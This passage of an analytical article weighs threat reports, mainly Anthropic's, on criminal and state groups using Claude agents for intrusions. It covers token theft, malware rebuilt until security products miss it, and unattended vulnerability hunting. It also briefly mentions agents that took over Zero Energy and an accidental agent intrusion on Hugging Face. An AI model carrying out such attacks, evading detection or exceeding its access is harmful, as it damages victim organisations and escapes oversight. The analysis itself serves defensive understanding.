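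The strongest evidence of unaided work comes from attacks by criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic says the operators typically gave Claude a general goal and may often not have understood the systems they were attacking. Where that is true, the agents must have made many of the technical decisions, which counts strongly against the view that a skilled person still steers every important step.

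People were much more involved in a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and a person chose each one. Even so, the operation is the best evidence from real attackers of adaptation after detection. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious software. If a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the software until it went undetected, and the group then used it in live operations. People stepped in mainly to refine these automated routines.

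This is a narrow kind of adaptation. The agents had to get a program past products that they could test against repeatedly. They did not have to work out what a security team knew or return to a network after being removed. Anthropic describes similar repairs to software already installed on victims' machines, but says the group "used Claude" to make them, so it is unclear how much of the work people did. It says only that attackers can "at least in theory" outpace defenders this way.

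In a third operation, GTG-10007, the attackers left agents unattended mostly to do research and collect public material, where a mistake was unlikely to alert a victim. The Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents search for flaws in security and network products around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected documents from public websites on a schedule. The agents saved their target lists and progress between sessions, so the work could continue for longer than any single run. But Anthropic reports that the operators took part in the intrusions themselves.

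Threat reports seldom describe failures, but Anthropic describes one by GTG-50020, a group of Russian-speaking criminals. With help from AI agents, the group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or agents chose the routes, so the failure can't be blamed on the agents alone.

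In the last case, GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 (33%). That is at least twice the rate in GTG-1002, but political parties and small media outlets are probably easier targets than major technology companies. The activist also tried to keep access even if a victim restored its systems from backups. It isn't clear whether Claude suggested this or whether it ever worked.

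Anthropic says people still kept the decisions that mattered most to them, especially about choosing targets, making money and reviewing results. It also says more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### The cases compared

The table shows the answers to the five questions for each case. "Not disclosed" means the publisher doesn't say, and "unclear" means the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

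| Case | Chose the targets | Built the system | Approved key steps | Repaired failures | Used the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (Chinese state espionage) | People | People | People, before attacks and before taking data | People checked findings; other repairs not disclosed | People, probably including other teams |
| exploit_agent (Russian-speaking hackers) | Unclear | People | Nobody, according to Google | Unclear | Unclear |
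| GTG-50014 (suspected ShinyHunters affiliates) | People, often using leads from automated searches | People | Few or no approvals in the most automated thefts | Mostly agents | People, through extortion and sales |
| GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | People | People, with Claude | People directed intrusions; some scheduled theft ran alone | Agents rebuilt detected software; people refined the routines | People, after AI had sorted the data |
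| GTG-10007 (Chinese-speaking operators) | People set the scope; software extended the list | People, with Claude | People took part in intrusions; research ran alone | Agents, for code under development | People |
| GTG-50020 (Russian-speaking criminals) | People | People, partly with public software | Some work directed by people, some unsupervised | Not disclosed | People, through attempted extortion |
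| GTG-50029 (French-speaking activist) | One person | One person, with Claude | Minimal human input | The person and Claude together | One person, who published the data |

No case has "nobody" or "agents" in every column that covers the period after the system was built. The exploit_agent case comes closest, but three of its five answers are unclear. The ShinyHunters cases are next closest, and they have a fuller record of what agents did inside victims' networks.

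### Faster and cheaper, but not new

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's NCSC in November 2026, reports that organisations in several sectors have described attacks with agent software originally designed for authorised security testing. The NCSC found that attackers with this software work faster and search more thoroughly than those without it, learn from failures immediately and spend little. But it did not see them exploit any new weaknesses, and it thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

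This doesn't contradict Google's claim about autonomy, because an agent could run an entire campaign alone using only old techniques. The NCSC compared attackers who have agent software with attackers who don't, so its judgement doesn't show how much of the work people did.

Its findings help explain why people remain involved. If ordinary weaknesses are plentiful and agents are cheap to run, an attacker gains much from having agents do the slow work but little from letting them choose the victim. The absence of fully autonomous campaigns may therefore be due as much to attackers' preferences as to the limits of the models.

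The NCSC also describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect, which agrees with controlled tests. It warns, however, that future software may put more emphasis on stealth. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly describe campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system and left distinctive traces (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*).

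### What threat reports miss

Traces of this kind can suggest that an attacker used AI, but they seldom show how much a person did. The security firm Volexity, quoted by The Stack, warned in 2025 that no single piece of evidence can prove that an attacker used a language model. It based its finding about one group on a combination of signs, including nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of the group's campaigns. Even if such signs prove that a model was involved, a person may have approved every step on a computer that the investigators never saw.

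Statistics about attacks have the same weakness. Otto reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers exploited before the maker knew about them, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't show who or what found the flaws.

AI companies can see more because they have records of what users asked their models to do, but only on their own services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that skilled attackers may choose open models or other suppliers to avoid being watched. The most capable operations could therefore be missing from Anthropic's reports. Operations that failed early and left nothing worth investigating could also be missing.

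Publishers also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Mishcon de Reya reports that in an earlier set of 832 accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software and only 6.5% (about 54) had used it to help them spread inside a network. So most misuse in that set fell far short of an agent running a campaign.

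Another problem is that the records end when Anthropic finds an operation and closes the accounts behind it. An operation that lasted a month might otherwise have lasted a year, or its agents might have stalled the following week.

The attackers also did not use the best models available. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in any of the cyber operations. We therefore can't tell from these cases what the attackers would have achieved with Mythos 5, let alone with the models that took over Zero Energy in November.

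Commercial interests may affect what companies publish and how they describe it. Unit 42's article appears with a list of more than a dozen Palo Alto Networks products and services. In its September report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI developers, some of them its competitors, of copying Claude's abilities, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. These interests are a reason to give more weight to counts and times than to words such as "autonomous".

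Even the numbers can change meaning when news outlets repeat them. CyberScoop writes that the Russian espionage campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure covers every organisation the group targeted, including those that appeared only in its plans.

Companies could make their reports much more informative without helping attackers. For each operation, they could state how many times a person intervened after the start, how many of those interventions were corrections, how long the agents worked between interventions, and how many attempts failed. Investigators had unusually full records of the accidental intrusion on Hugging Face because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which let outsiders examine the records. For deliberate attacks, the AI supplier often has the most comparable records.
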